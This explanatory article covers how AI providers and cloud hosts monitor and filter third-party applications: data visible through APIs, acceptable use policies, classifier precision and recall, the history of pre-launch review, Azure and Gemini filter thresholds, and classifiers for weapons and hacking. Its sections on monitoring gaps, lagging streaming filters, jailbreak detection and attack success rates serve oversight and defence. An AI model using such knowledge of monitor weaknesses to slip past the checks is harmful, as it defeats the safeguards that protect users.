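# How AI model platforms monitor and filter third-party applications, and what they should disclose

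## What is a third-party application on an AI model platform, and who can see what it does?

An AI model platform is a service that lets outside people and firms build products on a company's AI model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run one, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to models. A third-party application is one of these outside products, such as a tutoring site or a customer-service bot. The provider is the company that runs the model, the developer is the person or firm that builds the application, and the end user is whoever types into it.

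Providers publish rules on what people may do with their models, and they use filters, traffic analysis and human reviewers to catch applications that break them. This is harder than policing their own chatbots, because a provider may have no contact with an application's end users. The Center for American Progress, in *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), gave the example of My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat that ran on OpenAI's technology. ChatGPT users could report a bad answer directly to OpenAI, but My AI users reported it to Snapchat, and OpenAI did not require developers to pass such reports on. My AI users could still reach OpenAI through a feedback form on its website, but finding the form took effort.

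### One request, from the child to the model and back

Suppose a small company sells a homework helper for ten-year-olds and runs it on a large provider's model. A child asks it how the guillotine worked.

The question goes to the developer's server before the provider sees anything. The developer may have the child's name, age and school, knows what is on the screen, and could stop the question at that point.

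Next the application combines the question with instructions that the developer wrote in advance, usually called a system prompt. For example, the developer might tell the model to act as a patient tutor for primary-school pupils and to give hints before answers. The application may also add earlier turns of the conversation or a page from a textbook. The provider receives all of this. The system prompt is its best clue to what the product is for, but it is the developer's own description and can lack detail or be false.

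The package then travels through the API, the interface that carries requests to the model and answers back. It includes the developer's API key, a secret string that links the request to a customer's account. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) lists the data Google collects from paying developers who use its Gemini models, including prompts with their system instructions and files, responses, account settings, billing history, the length of each request, any safety filter it triggered, and IP addresses. If the request comes from the developer's server, the IP address is the server's, not the tablet's. The key also identifies the developer, not the child, so a thousand pupils' questions arrive under one account unless the developer attaches a code for each pupil, called a safety identifier.

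The model runs on the provider's machines, so the provider has the complete answer too, and it sets its own policy on how long to keep the exchange. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or needed to prevent harm. Those logs can contain the request, the answer and the output of OpenAI's classifiers, models that score text for signs of prohibited content.

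The answer then goes back to the developer, and the provider can't see what happens to it next. The provider's log is the same whether the application shows the child the text unchanged, runs it through another filter first, or pastes it into a worksheet for a whole class.

The child's age is the most awkward gap in what a provider knows. The provider can guess it from the instructions, or from a pupil who mentions being in year five, but normally has no record to check the guess against. Anthropic, in its *Child safety guidance for developers*, tells developers that they are best placed to handle their own product's risks because they control its design, its users and the flow of content through it. That accurately describes who knows what, but it also leaves much of the work to the developer.

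### Four routes to a model

The homework helper could reach the same model in several ways, and the choice changes who is watching.

The simplest route is the **direct API**, where the developer has an account with the provider. The provider holds the logs described above and can cut the developer off. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 lets it limit or suspend a customer's access for breaking the agreement or its policies. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to give notice first, but may skip this where necessary. It can also ask a customer to suspend an individual end user's account, and do so itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. But the child using the homework helper has an account with the developer, if with anyone, so OpenAI's own contractual remedy is to suspend the developer's access, which also shuts out every other pupil.

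A developer can also rent the model from a cloud company. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from several makers through its Bedrock service. *Data protection* explains that AWS copies each maker's software into accounts that its Bedrock team runs. The makers cannot enter those accounts, so they cannot see the logs, prompts or answers. What AWS keeps depends on the model, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores traffic for up to 30 days if a classifier flags it. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it stores all traffic for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some large customers, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. AWS sends none of this to OpenAI or Anthropic. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the account holder with questions, and it can suspend access to one model or the whole service.

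Microsoft has a similar arrangement for the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure, its cloud. It does not make customers' prompts available to OpenAI, and Microsoft employees review suspicious ones. But the company that bills the developer is not always the one that reviews content. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, a developer using Anthropic's models on Azure pays through Microsoft's marketplace, while Anthropic operates the service, in some cases on Microsoft's hardware and in others on its own. Content that Anthropic's safety systems flag goes to Anthropic for review. A developer who wants to know who might read a pupil's question therefore has to look up the particular model on the particular cloud.

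Some third-party applications are offered in a **store inside the provider's own product**. ChatGPT users can build and share customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and outside companies can connect their services to it as apps. The end users are OpenAI's own users, and their conversations take place on OpenAI's systems. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the company may remove any GPT at any time, for any reason, without telling its builder. End users can report a GPT from within ChatGPT. OpenAI may also review, refuse or remove apps, but it accepts no obligation to do so.

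OpenAI cannot see what happens on the developer's side of an app in the store. When someone uses an app, ChatGPT may send the outside service parts of the conversation and details such as the user's country and state. OpenAI disclaims responsibility for that data once it has been sent, unless OpenAI owns the service that receives it.

The last route runs through an **intermediary**, a service that passes developers' requests on to models from many providers. OpenRouter, one such service, records metadata for each request, such as its length and how long the answer took. It keeps the text only if the customer opts in, if screening flags possible child sexual abuse material, or if the request goes to certain models with a special retention rule to prevent abuse. Each provider keeps logs under its own policy, so a provider may have the text of a request while only the intermediary knows which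 customer sent it.

Both the intermediary and the model provider can restrict access. OpenRouter reserves the right in its *Terms of Service* to suspend or limit a customer's keys or account. The provider can cut off its own customer, but that customer is the intermediary, so this would also affect other applications that reach the provider's models through it. OpenAI's standard agreement forbids customers to resell access to their accounts or transfer API keys, so an intermediary needs separate permission.

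### The rules, and whom they bind

All these companies enforce an acceptable use policy, which is a provider's published list of things nobody may do with its models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 model makers and found 127 distinct prohibitions. Anthropic's policy had 69, and Writer, a smaller company, had 14. Bans on disinformation and harassment were the most common, each in 26 policies, while only seven policies explicitly mentioned weapons.

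Model makers also publish model cards, which describe what a model is meant for and list uses outside its scope. These cards are advice, whereas an acceptable use policy has legal force because the provider includes it in its terms of service or, for downloadable models, in the licence. Breaking the policy gives the provider grounds to restrict or ban an account.

In the homework example, the provider's contract binds the developer but not the child, who has made no agreement with the provider. xAI (2025), the maker of the Grok models, states in its enterprise terms that giving end users access to its service creates no direct contract between them and xAI, and that the customer is responsible for each of them. OpenAI's customers similarly promise not to let end users break its policies, accept responsibility for everything that happens under their account, and agree to cover the cost of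 third-party claims that arise from their applications. The provider's rules therefore reach the child only through whatever terms, filters and supervision the developer sets up. The store is the exception, since people who use a GPT have accepted OpenAI's terms themselves.

This makes the developer answerable both for building a product for a forbidden purpose and for an end user's abuse of a legitimate product. In a blog post with the same title as his paper, Klyman makes the related point that enforcement over an API differs from enforcement in a chat window because the provider has to worry about mass production of prohibited content and about whole services that violate its policies.

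Resale makes it somewhat less clear which rules apply. Klyman notes that contracts between model makers and the cloud companies that distribute their models often contain use restrictions, but outsiders cannot tell how far those contracts alter the published policy. AWS checks Bedrock traffic against its own rules and the model maker's.

Whether a developer can offer the homework helper depends on the provider's rules. Google would not allow it on the Gemini API, because its terms exclude applications that are aimed at under-18s or that they are likely to use. Anthropic closes its own consumer products to minors, but in *Updating our Usage Policy* it opened its API to organisations that build for them, with tutoring as one of its examples. Anthropic expects these organisations to have safeguards such as age verification and content filtering, and requires them to tell users that they are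 talking to an AI. It says it will audit them periodically, and a developer with a persistently high rate of violations can lose its account.

OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* also permits such products, leaves filters, monitoring and any age checks to the developer, and reserves a right for OpenAI to audit. It adds that a developer should not process the personal data of children under 13 without first switching on zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI keeps customers' requests and answers out of its abuse monitoring logs, except for images that look like child sexual abuse material. The rule protects children's privacy, but it also means that OpenAI keeps the least evidence about some of the youngest people using its models.

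### Counting a classifier's mistakes

OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Microsoft all use classifiers to pick out suspicious traffic. An earlier version of AWS's abuse detection page described a classifier as an algorithm that takes in a model's inputs and outputs and assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. The company then chooses the confidence level at which something is flagged. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless requests, such as a child's question about the guillotine.

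Four figures describe how well this works. Take an invented batch of 1,000 requests, in which somebody has established the truth about every one:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Permitted | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

- **Prevalence** is the share of all requests that break the rules, caught or not: 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Real traffic need not look anything like this; the number keeps the sums easy.
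- **Precision** is the share of flagged requests that really do break the rules: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- **Recall** is the share of rule-breaking requests that the classifier flagged: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of permitted requests that the classifier flagged by mistake: 45 of 900, or 5%.

People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. In this batch, the classifier flags only one in 20 permitted requests, but more than a third of the requests it flags are permitted.

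To measure precision, reviewers need to check only the 125 flagged requests. To measure recall or prevalence, they also need to check the 875 requests that the classifier passed, or a fair sample of them, which they can do only if those requests were kept. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS retains only the flagged traffic, so a reviewer working from that store could calculate precision but not recall, because the 20 missed violations would not be in it. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS generally keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, which makes it possible to measure recall and prevalence too.

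## What does a provider check before an application goes live?

A developer can launch an ordinary application built on OpenAI's API without showing it to OpenAI first. Before October 2022, the developer had to wait for approval. OpenAI's advance checks now mostly cover who the customer is and which models or privileges the customer wants, and it relies on monitoring to catch applications that break its rules.

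### How OpenAI stopped reviewing applications

The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company was selling access to GPT-3, an early language model. That month, OpenAI clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. In March it added detailed case-by-case requirements, and by November its guidelines listed uses it would almost always approve and uses it disallowed.

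OpenAI required approval partly to prevent misuse. According to a programming handbook from Packt, approval also helped the company plan for the computing resources an application would need at launch and as it grew.

In November 2021 OpenAI removed the waiting list for its API, so anyone in a supported country could sign up and experiment immediately, but it still reviewed applications before they went live. OpenAI (2021) reported that tens of thousands of developers were using the platform by then. In the same announcement, it banned adult content, saying its system could not yet reliably distinguish harmful material from acceptable material.

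The changelog shows how quickly OpenAI dropped its remaining pre-launch checks. In March 2022 OpenAI reorganised its guidelines under the name "App Review", and in June it sorted applications into categories with requirements for each. From 25 October developers still had to submit their applications, but they no longer had to wait for an answer if they complied with the policies. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant called this a sort of self-assessment in which the owner could launch on time but would probably lose the investment if the application turned out to break the rules. On 9 November OpenAI stopped requiring registration and said it would look for violations using automated and manual methods.

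According to another forum thread, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company said it believed the change would prevent misuse more effectively and spare developers friction at the start. The benefit to developers is clear. The claim about misuse is plausible, because traffic shows what an application does rather than what its developer plans, but OpenAI gave no figures to support it. The change may also have been more gradual than the changelog suggests. *The company also launched a more powerful API* (2023), a news item from March 2023, still described the replacement of pre-launch review by a mostly automated system as a future change.

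### Checking the customer

Advance checks returned in another form in 2025. That April, OpenAI published plans to make organisations prove their identity before using some of its advanced models. The stated aim was to reduce unsafe use, according to the Indian newspaper *Business Standard* (Singh, 2025).

OpenAI currently may ask for business verification, individual verification or both, depending on the product. According to its *API Organization Verification*, a business supplies its legal name, address and official documents, along with accurate information about its activities or intended use. OpenAI may check these against company registers or tax records and screen the business for risk. An individual shows a physical government-issued photo ID and, if asked, takes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for somebody who has lost one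 account to return under another name.

An applicant who fails keeps any access they already had. OpenAI does not give further details about individual decisions, and its staff cannot manually override them, though some applicants can retry or appeal.

In the forum thread *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but not stream them?*, several developers objected to giving a photograph of their face to OpenAI or to an outside verification company. The original poster had noticed that an unverified organisation could get complete answers from GPT-5 but could not stream them, meaning receive them word by word as the model wrote. If the purpose was to keep a dangerous model from unknown customers, blocking only streaming was a strange choice, since those customers could still get the same text.

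OpenAI can use verification to confirm that the company behind a homework helper exists and to find out who runs the company, but verification does not involve trying out the homework helper.

### Restricted access for sensitive fields

OpenAI runs stricter checks for models that could do serious damage if misused. Its *Cybersecurity checks* rates GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical" and the older GPT-5.6 Cyber as "High" under the company's framework for grading dangerous capabilities. Security specialists apply for access through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Approval at one level, Daybreak Blue, covers only a named person or service using a particular model in a particular project. The next level, Daybreak Red, needs a separate approval, and verifying an identity or already having Blue is not enough to get it. Customers must also list the internet addresses their requests will come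 from before sending anything to GPT-6 Cyber.

Even this programme controls access to the model and leaves the application to the developer. OpenAI advises developers whose software can take sensitive actions to check each proposed action against the agreed scope of the work, keep audit logs, and block actions when the check is unavailable.

In biology, developers can use the ordinary model by default, with automatic checks on their requests. Organisations doing beneficial work in the life sciences can apply to a special access programme for a less restricted version of the service. Developers who don't apply are more likely to run into the ordinary model's safeguards.

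National security, intelligence and law enforcement uses need OpenAI's review and approval under the usage policies. OpenAI considers the customer, the proposed use, the safeguards and the customer's commitments to comply, and any approval applies only to that customer and use. Of the current checks, this is the most like the 2021 system, because somebody at OpenAI examines a specific plan before it starts. The requirement predates the November 2026 rewrite of the policies, since the October 2025 version already included it for national security work (OpenAI, 2025).

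### What Microsoft and Anthropic ask for

Microsoft also lets most customers start without registering a use. For the models it sells on Azure, it requires a form only from customers who want access to a model it has designated "Limited Access" or who want to weaken the protections. Any customer can adjust how severe a text must be before the content filter acts, but needs approval to turn the filter partly or wholly off or to change the abuse monitoring. Microsoft considers such requests only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, so a three-person tutoring company would probably have to keep the filters on. According to the Center for American Progress, the form for modified abuse monitoring in 2024 asked about the applicant's size and industry and offered seven narrow use cases.

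Microsoft can admit most applications without reviewing them first because its filters and monitoring cover them once they are live. It reviews customers in advance when their applications would not have that coverage, which is a sensible use of reviewers' time.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in force since 12 November, clarified the requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance and added controls for cases where Claude models take physical actions on their own. Developers have to meet these conditions, but that does not mean Anthropic inspects their applications before launch. Anthropic also restricts access by region, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that the company had clarified which people and businesses these restrictions cover.

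### Review in the store

Store applications get more scrutiny because the provider offers them to its own users. For GPTs, much of the checking is automatic. OpenAI described these checks in a report under the EU's Digital Services Act, covering most of 2024. Software checks a GPT when its builder first makes it shareable and again when the builder submits it to the store. The software relies largely on the technology behind OpenAI's public moderation tool, which scores text and images for categories such as harassment, self-harm and violence. Separate classifiers check for store entries that may impersonate a known brand to deceive users.

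OpenAI can keep a GPT off the store's front page, keep it out of the store, or prevent anyone but its builder from using it. The automatic system can remove a GPT or block sharing by itself, for example because the content is hateful or unsuitable for all ages. Outside researchers have tested published GPTs to see what gets past these checks.

Apps that connect ChatGPT to an outside company's service go through a fuller process, which OpenAI opened to submissions in December 2025. The developer now packages the app as a "plugin", uploads it, fixes any problems an automated scan finds, and waits for review. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) forbid developers from hiding or misrepresenting what an app does when they submit it, and allow OpenAI's staff and contractors to test it.

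Some developers have complained about how long it takes to get updates to approved apps reviewed. In the forum thread *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, Jonathan wrote that he had many small improvements to make but hesitated to start if approval would take another 90 days. Another developer said that re-approval should not take weeks, let alone months. A later reply said that publication had become much faster.

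A participant in the same thread asked how OpenAI could keep the approved version of such an app fixed, since it runs partly on the developer's own server. The developer submits the server's address, but can still change the software running there. Under the current rules, OpenAI doesn't try to keep everything fixed. After first publication, it picks up changes on the server automatically, and eligible updates go live once they pass automated checks. Only changes to the plugin's description or to its packaged instructions, called skills, require a new upload. This removes much of the delay, but part of what users get may never have gone through the original review.

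### The 2026 rule on intermediaries

Since 20 November 2026, anyone running a service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models has needed the company's review and approval first. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave model routers and AI gateways, services like OpenRouter, as examples. An approved intermediary must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate enforcement.

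An application that only uses an OpenAI model to power its own features does not need this approval. The homework helper is therefore exempt, though the rest of the usage policies still apply to it. The policy does not define how little an application can add to the model before it counts as an intermediary. A site that offers little more than a text box and a choice of OpenAI models would be hard to classify.

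The rule addresses a real gap in what OpenAI can see, because all of an intermediary's users reach it as one customer. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reported that some resellers use stolen, leaked or discounted accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price. It cited an academic audit, *Real Money, Fake Models*, in which resold models performed up to 47% worse than the official ones and failed 46% of the tests meant to confirm their identity. Another study it cited covered 28 paid resellers and 400 free ones. Nine of them injected malicious code and one stole cryptocurrency.

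Approval will probably do little about the worst of these sellers. OpenAI's standard agreement already prohibited reselling account access, and someone trading in stolen accounts won't apply for approval. The rule has more effect on established services that want to stay in business. One example in the article is b.ai, a router with more than two million users that advertises blockchain login and anonymous payment. It could give each account a safety identifier, but it would struggle to stop a banned customer from opening another account. Huxiu interprets the duty to coordinate enforcement to mean that a user banned by one intermediary should not be able to switch to another. That would be difficult if each service assigns its own identifiers.

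The same update spelled out OpenAI's ban on using its models to train competitors. Developers may not use the models or their outputs to produce training data, scores or feedback for a model intended as a substitute for OpenAI's, even if somebody else does the training. OpenAI's stated reason is that training on outputs can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. The ban also protects OpenAI's business, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two motives. Intermediaries matter here because they handle large volumes of requests and answers and can obscure who is collecting them. Huxiu speculates that OpenAI wants approved intermediaries to watch for such copying.

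### Approval in advance or monitoring afterwards

A large AI company could easily pay to review every new application once, although cost is the usual argument against doing so. If a provider received 50,000 new applications a year and spent an hour on each, it would need about 30 full-time reviewers. But applications change, and reviewing each one again every month would take about 350 reviewers and make developers wait for an answer every time. Some applications change far more often than monthly. The homework company can rewrite the instructions it sends to the model any afternoon, so a review done in March is weak evidence about the product children use in June.

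Monitoring avoids the queue and keeps up with changes, but it checks requests only after people have sent them. It also depends on what the provider can see and keep, so it is weakest for customers with zero data retention. Some faults hardly appear in traffic. A reviewer who opened the homework helper might notice that it had no age check or that it displayed pupils' conversations publicly, but the requests reaching the provider would look like ordinary questions about fractions.

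Advance approval therefore makes most sense where there are few applicants and each could do a lot of harm, as with specialist hacking models, or where one customer gives thousands of others access to the model. For other applications, a brief review at launch could still catch badly designed products, but the provider would also need to monitor them afterwards.

### Do providers require too little of developers?

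In 2024, the Center for American Progress examined the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. It found that none had made the changes it had recommended six months earlier, though it acknowledged that some had safety requirements in limited areas. Its most urgent demands were a way for end users to report problems to the model's maker, safety tools that are on by default, regular public reports on violations, and clear guidance for developers on how to comply.

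Parts of that complaint are now out of date. Microsoft's approval process makes filtering the default for models it sells on Azure. OpenAI's developer documentation now explains, with sample code, how to attach safety identifiers and what happens when its systems detect abuse. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in education, housing, medicine and other sensitive areas without human review. They also prohibit tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic requires specific safeguards from organisations that build for children.

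The complaint still has merit for an ordinary application. OpenAI describes safety identifiers as "recommended but not required", although a developer who omits them risks losing access for all its users if one user misbehaves. The usage policies don't require developers to pass end users' complaints on to OpenAI. Many of the rules also specify an outcome to avoid but let the developer decide how to avoid it. For instance, the tutoring company must not expose pupils to graphic violence or sexual material, but it can open to the public before anyone at OpenAI has looked at how it prevents that.

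## How are requests and answers filtered while an application runs?

Once an application is open to the public, the provider's first chance to catch a problem is during each request. A content filter checks a single request or answer as it passes and can block it, normally within a fraction of a second and without human review. Microsoft publishes enough about its Azure filters for a reader to trace a message through them from start to finish.

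### A message's path through Azure's filter

Suppose the homework company rents an OpenAI model on Azure, and a pupil asks how the guillotine worked. Classifiers rate the question for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists the possible ratings as safe, low, medium and high. The guillotine question might be rated low for violence and safe for everything else.

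The filter then compares each rating with a threshold. Azure's default threshold is medium in all four categories, so the filter blocks anything rated medium or high and lets the guillotine question through to the model. The classifiers also rate the model's answer, so an innocent question can still lead to a block if the answer describes an execution too graphically.

Azure can also attach its ratings to whatever it sends back, which Microsoft calls annotation. The developer can then see, for instance, that a message Azure let through had a low rating for self-harm.

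Azure also runs classifiers by default that look for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, and for answers that reproduce known text such as song lyrics or public code. Developers can switch on further checks for personal information and for claims that the source documents don't support. Microsoft says each point at which Azure checks a message adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds.

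In a chat, Azure rates the user's latest message on the four harm categories. The developer's system prompt is a separate part of the request. The homework company can use it to tell the model that its users are ten years old, and a hospital can use it to say that its users are psychiatrists, but neither explanation appears to affect the rating.

Some applications also let the model use tools, for example to search a school's calendar. Azure can check what the model sends to a tool and what the tool returns, but the developer has to set up these checks separately, and Microsoft still labels them a preview feature. In an example from Microsoft, an application filters questions and final answers for violence but doesn't check anything that passes between the model and its tools.

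What gets filtered depends on how Microsoft defines the severity levels, and its definitions overlap. Microsoft counts violent terms as safe in contexts such as history or education, but it also lists historical references to genocide and the Holocaust as medium, even when the writer doesn't endorse them. If a classifier followed the second rule, the default setting would block a pupil's question about Auschwitz. The self-harm definitions also overlap, with personal experiences listed under both low and medium. Microsoft trained and tested these text classifiers on eight languages, including English, Chinese and Portuguese, and warns that quality may vary in others.

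### When the answer arrives word by word

Streaming makes an answer harder to filter, because people can read the beginning before the model has written the end. By default, Azure briefly holds back each section of the answer while it checks it, and releases it only if it passes. The text then appears in chunks, but Azure has checked all of it, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*.

Customers who find this too slow can choose an asynchronous filter. Azure then sends each piece of text as soon as the model produces it, and the classifiers check it slightly later. If they find a violation, Microsoft guarantees that Azure will stop the stream and notify the application within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is around 170 words, enough for a child to read something upsetting. Microsoft advises developers who use this mode to remove the flagged text from the screen themselves,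 and recommends the default mode for products such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

Microsoft's documentation includes a sample record of an answer blocked partway through. A user asked for the lyrics to "Hey Jude", and Azure rated the request safe in all four harm categories. The model streamed its answer word by word until the check for copyrighted text, which lagged behind the output, stopped it. By then, the text under review was almost 1,000 characters long.

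### What the developer finds out

When Azure blocks a request, the application receives an error with the code "content_filter" and the category responsible. When Azure cuts off a streamed answer, the request still counts as successful, and "content_filter" is listed as the reason the answer ended. An application that checks only for errors could display a partial answer as if it were complete.

The annotations show a severity level for each harm category but not what in the text led to it. Microsoft charges the developer for evaluating a blocked prompt and, if it stops an answer partway, for the words already generated.

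The homework company decides what the pupil sees. If it hasn't planned for the error, the pupil will probably get a message that makes the site look broken.

Google's Gemini API also returns an error and withholds the blocked text. Google's *Safety settings* lists the error codes, which include "safety" for its ordinary filters, "jailbreak", and "blocklist". Google's sample error message mentions only "harmful content" and includes a request to modify the input. Developers can find the category and its probability by trying the request in AI Studio, Google's testing tool.

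Microsoft also gives Azure customers a dashboard that shows the share of requests the filter blocked, broken down by category, and the severity of flagged content, including content the filter let through. This would help the homework company notice a sudden rise in self-harm ratings. The dashboard wouldn't show how many blocks were mistakes, because someone would have to read the messages to know that. For persistent mistakes, Microsoft suggests trying a different severity level and then contacting support.

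### What a customer may change

Azure customers can set different thresholds for each harm category, and for requests and answers. The homework company could block even low-severity sexual content in answers while leaving the threshold for questions at medium. It could also add a list of forbidden words. Azure also allows different settings for individual requests, which would help if teachers and pupils shared one product.

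Customers need Microsoft's approval to have Azure rate messages without blocking any, or to turn the filter off. Only "managed" customers can apply, and according to Microsoft's guide to its older Azure portal, it is currently impossible to become one. For a new company, the loosest available setting may therefore be the high threshold, which blocks only the most severe content.

The names of these settings are easy to misread. A low threshold blocks the most, because it catches everything rated low, medium or high. Microsoft explains this correctly in its overview of the controls, but in the same table it wrongly labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive". A developer of a children's product who trusted the labels would choose High and get the weakest filter available without approval.

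### Similar sentences from a clinic and a classroom

A second company in this example makes software that turns psychiatrists' dictation into patient records. Both companies send sentences about self-harm through the same filter. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100, with low severity starting at 25, medium at 50 and high at 75.

| Application | Message | Score | Low threshold | Medium threshold (default) | High threshold |
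|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | "Patient has thoughts of hurting herself and is asking for help." | 35 | Block | Pass | Pass |
| Medical | "Patient has hurt herself most nights since March and wants to continue." | 60 | Block | Block | Pass |
| Medical | "Patient described in detail how he plans to end his life." | 80 | Block | Block | Block |
| Homework | "I have thoughts of hurting myself. Can somebody help me?" | 36 | Block | Pass | Pass |
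| Homework | "I've hurt myself most nights since March and I want to continue." | 62 | Block | Block | Pass |
| Homework | "Why does the girl in our class novel hurt herself?" | 30 | Block | Pass | Pass |

The medical company needs all three of its notes to pass the filter. The default setting blocks two of them. The high threshold blocks only one, but that note describes the patient in the most danger. The company would therefore have to turn the filter off.

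The homework company wants to catch both messages in which pupils write about themselves, so that it can show those pupils a carefully written reply with a helpline number and alert an adult. The low threshold catches both but also blocks the question about the novel. The default threshold misses the pupil who is asking for help, and the high threshold misses both.

A more accurate classifier would not remove the conflict between the two companies. The psychiatrist's note and the pupil's message score 60 and 62 because they describe nearly the same thing. They differ in who is writing and why, information that the developer has but the filter mostly lacks. That is a good reason to let developers choose their own thresholds. It also explains why Microsoft wants to know more about a customer before turning a filter off, since a customer could falsely claim to run a clinic.

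Blocking a message does not necessarily protect the person who wrote it. If the filter blocks a child's message and the developer has prepared nothing, the child gets an error message, whereas the model may well have responded kindly and encouraged the child to talk to somebody. The homework company could keep the default threshold, use annotations to watch for self-harm ratings of "low", and add a second check to separate pupils in distress from pupils doing their English homework.

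The medical company's problem has a real counterpart. In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's question forum, Müller (2025) reported that the self-harm filter was blocking transcripts of clinical psychology and psychiatry sessions. The users were licensed clinicians, and the patients had consented. Support staff said they had forwarded the request for an exception, but Müller had seen no change.

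### Filters that providers impose and tools that they offer

Google leaves its adjustable filters off unless a developer turns them on, at least for Gemini 2.5 and later models. The filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Google says this is because the models are safe enough by themselves for most uses. It gives video game dialogue as an example of where a developer might accept more dangerous content.

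Google also has protections that no customer can change. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, these are always active and cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Google can therefore block a request to a Gemini application even when all the adjustable filters are off.

Azure's filters rate how severe content is, whereas the Gemini API's adjustable filters rate how likely it is to be unsafe. Google gives the example that "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second sentence more severe. A filter with a probability threshold can therefore block mild content that it rates as likely to be unsafe and pass much worse content that it rates as less likely to be.

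Google's services filter content differently. On its cloud platform for businesses, the default method considers both the probability and the severity of harm, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. A developer who moves an application between these services should test the filters again, even if the threshold has the same name on both.

Amazon sells filtering as a separate feature called Bedrock Guardrails. The developer creates a guardrail, chooses a filter strength for categories such as hate, insults, violence and misconduct, and attaches the guardrail to requests. The strength setting determines how confident the classifier must be before the filter blocks something. High strength blocks even low-confidence matches, so it is the strictest setting on Bedrock, whereas a high threshold on Azure is the most permissive. The developer also writes the message shown when the guardrail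 blocks something, which the homework company could use to point a distressed pupil towards help.

AWS enforces its acceptable use policy through the separate abuse detection system, which runs whether or not the customer has a guardrail. A guardrail may make the product better, but it doesn't show that AWS is enforcing the policy, because the developer can loosen or remove it.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is another optional tool. The developer sends it text or an image, and it returns a score in each of 13 categories and an overall flag. It is free, but it doesn't block anything. A developer such as the homework company has to write the code that calls it and decide what to do with the result.

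The endpoint has three self-harm categories, which cover content that depicts or encourages self-harm, statements by people that they are harming themselves or intend to, and instructions for self-harm. The intent category could serve as the homework company's second check, since the pupil who writes "I've hurt myself" should score much higher on it than the one asking about the novel. Azure rates both messages on a single severity scale.

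The endpoint's scores run from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the content breaks the rules. An answer on Microsoft's forum, *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, warns against reading the scores as probabilities. A developer therefore has to choose a threshold by testing on its own users' messages, and may have to test again when OpenAI updates the model behind the endpoint. OpenAI reported a 42% improvement on a multilingual test when it introduced a new version in 2024, but the homework company can't use that average to choose its threshold.

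### Stricter classifiers for biology and hacking

General filters look for content such as threats, hatred and graphic descriptions, but a request for help with a biological weapon might contain none of these and read like a microbiology textbook. For their most capable models, providers therefore run additional classifiers that ordinary customers can't adjust.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built an early version of this kind of filter. The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For instance, it might allow a question about how a common medicine works but forbid instructions for making a nerve agent. A language model then generated many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, which the researchers used to train one classifier for requests and another for answers.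 The answer classifier updates its score as each piece of the answer appears and can stop the answer partway through.

Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden information out of a Claude model. They cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary Claude conversations that ended in a refusal by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. That is a large expense for a provider to add to every request when only a tiny fraction of requests concern weapons.

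*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces both refusals and computing by checking exchanges in two stages. The first stage checks all traffic using the model's own internal activity, which takes little extra computing. If an exchange looks suspicious, the system passes it to a more powerful classifier that considers the request and the answer together. A false alarm in the first stage usually leads only to a second check, so Anthropic can make that stage very sensitive without refusing many harmless requests. The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed about 1% more computing. Its checks used a fortieth as much computing as a single large classifier that examined every exchange.

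Other companies have adopted similar designs. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 described a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model that judges whether the content is dangerous. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár et al., 2026) studied ways to detect hacking requests by checking the internal activity of Google's models, which takes little computing power. Checks that worked on short requests often failed on long ones, so the researchers redesigned them. Combining these checks with a language model that reviewed the text gave the best accuracy for the money.

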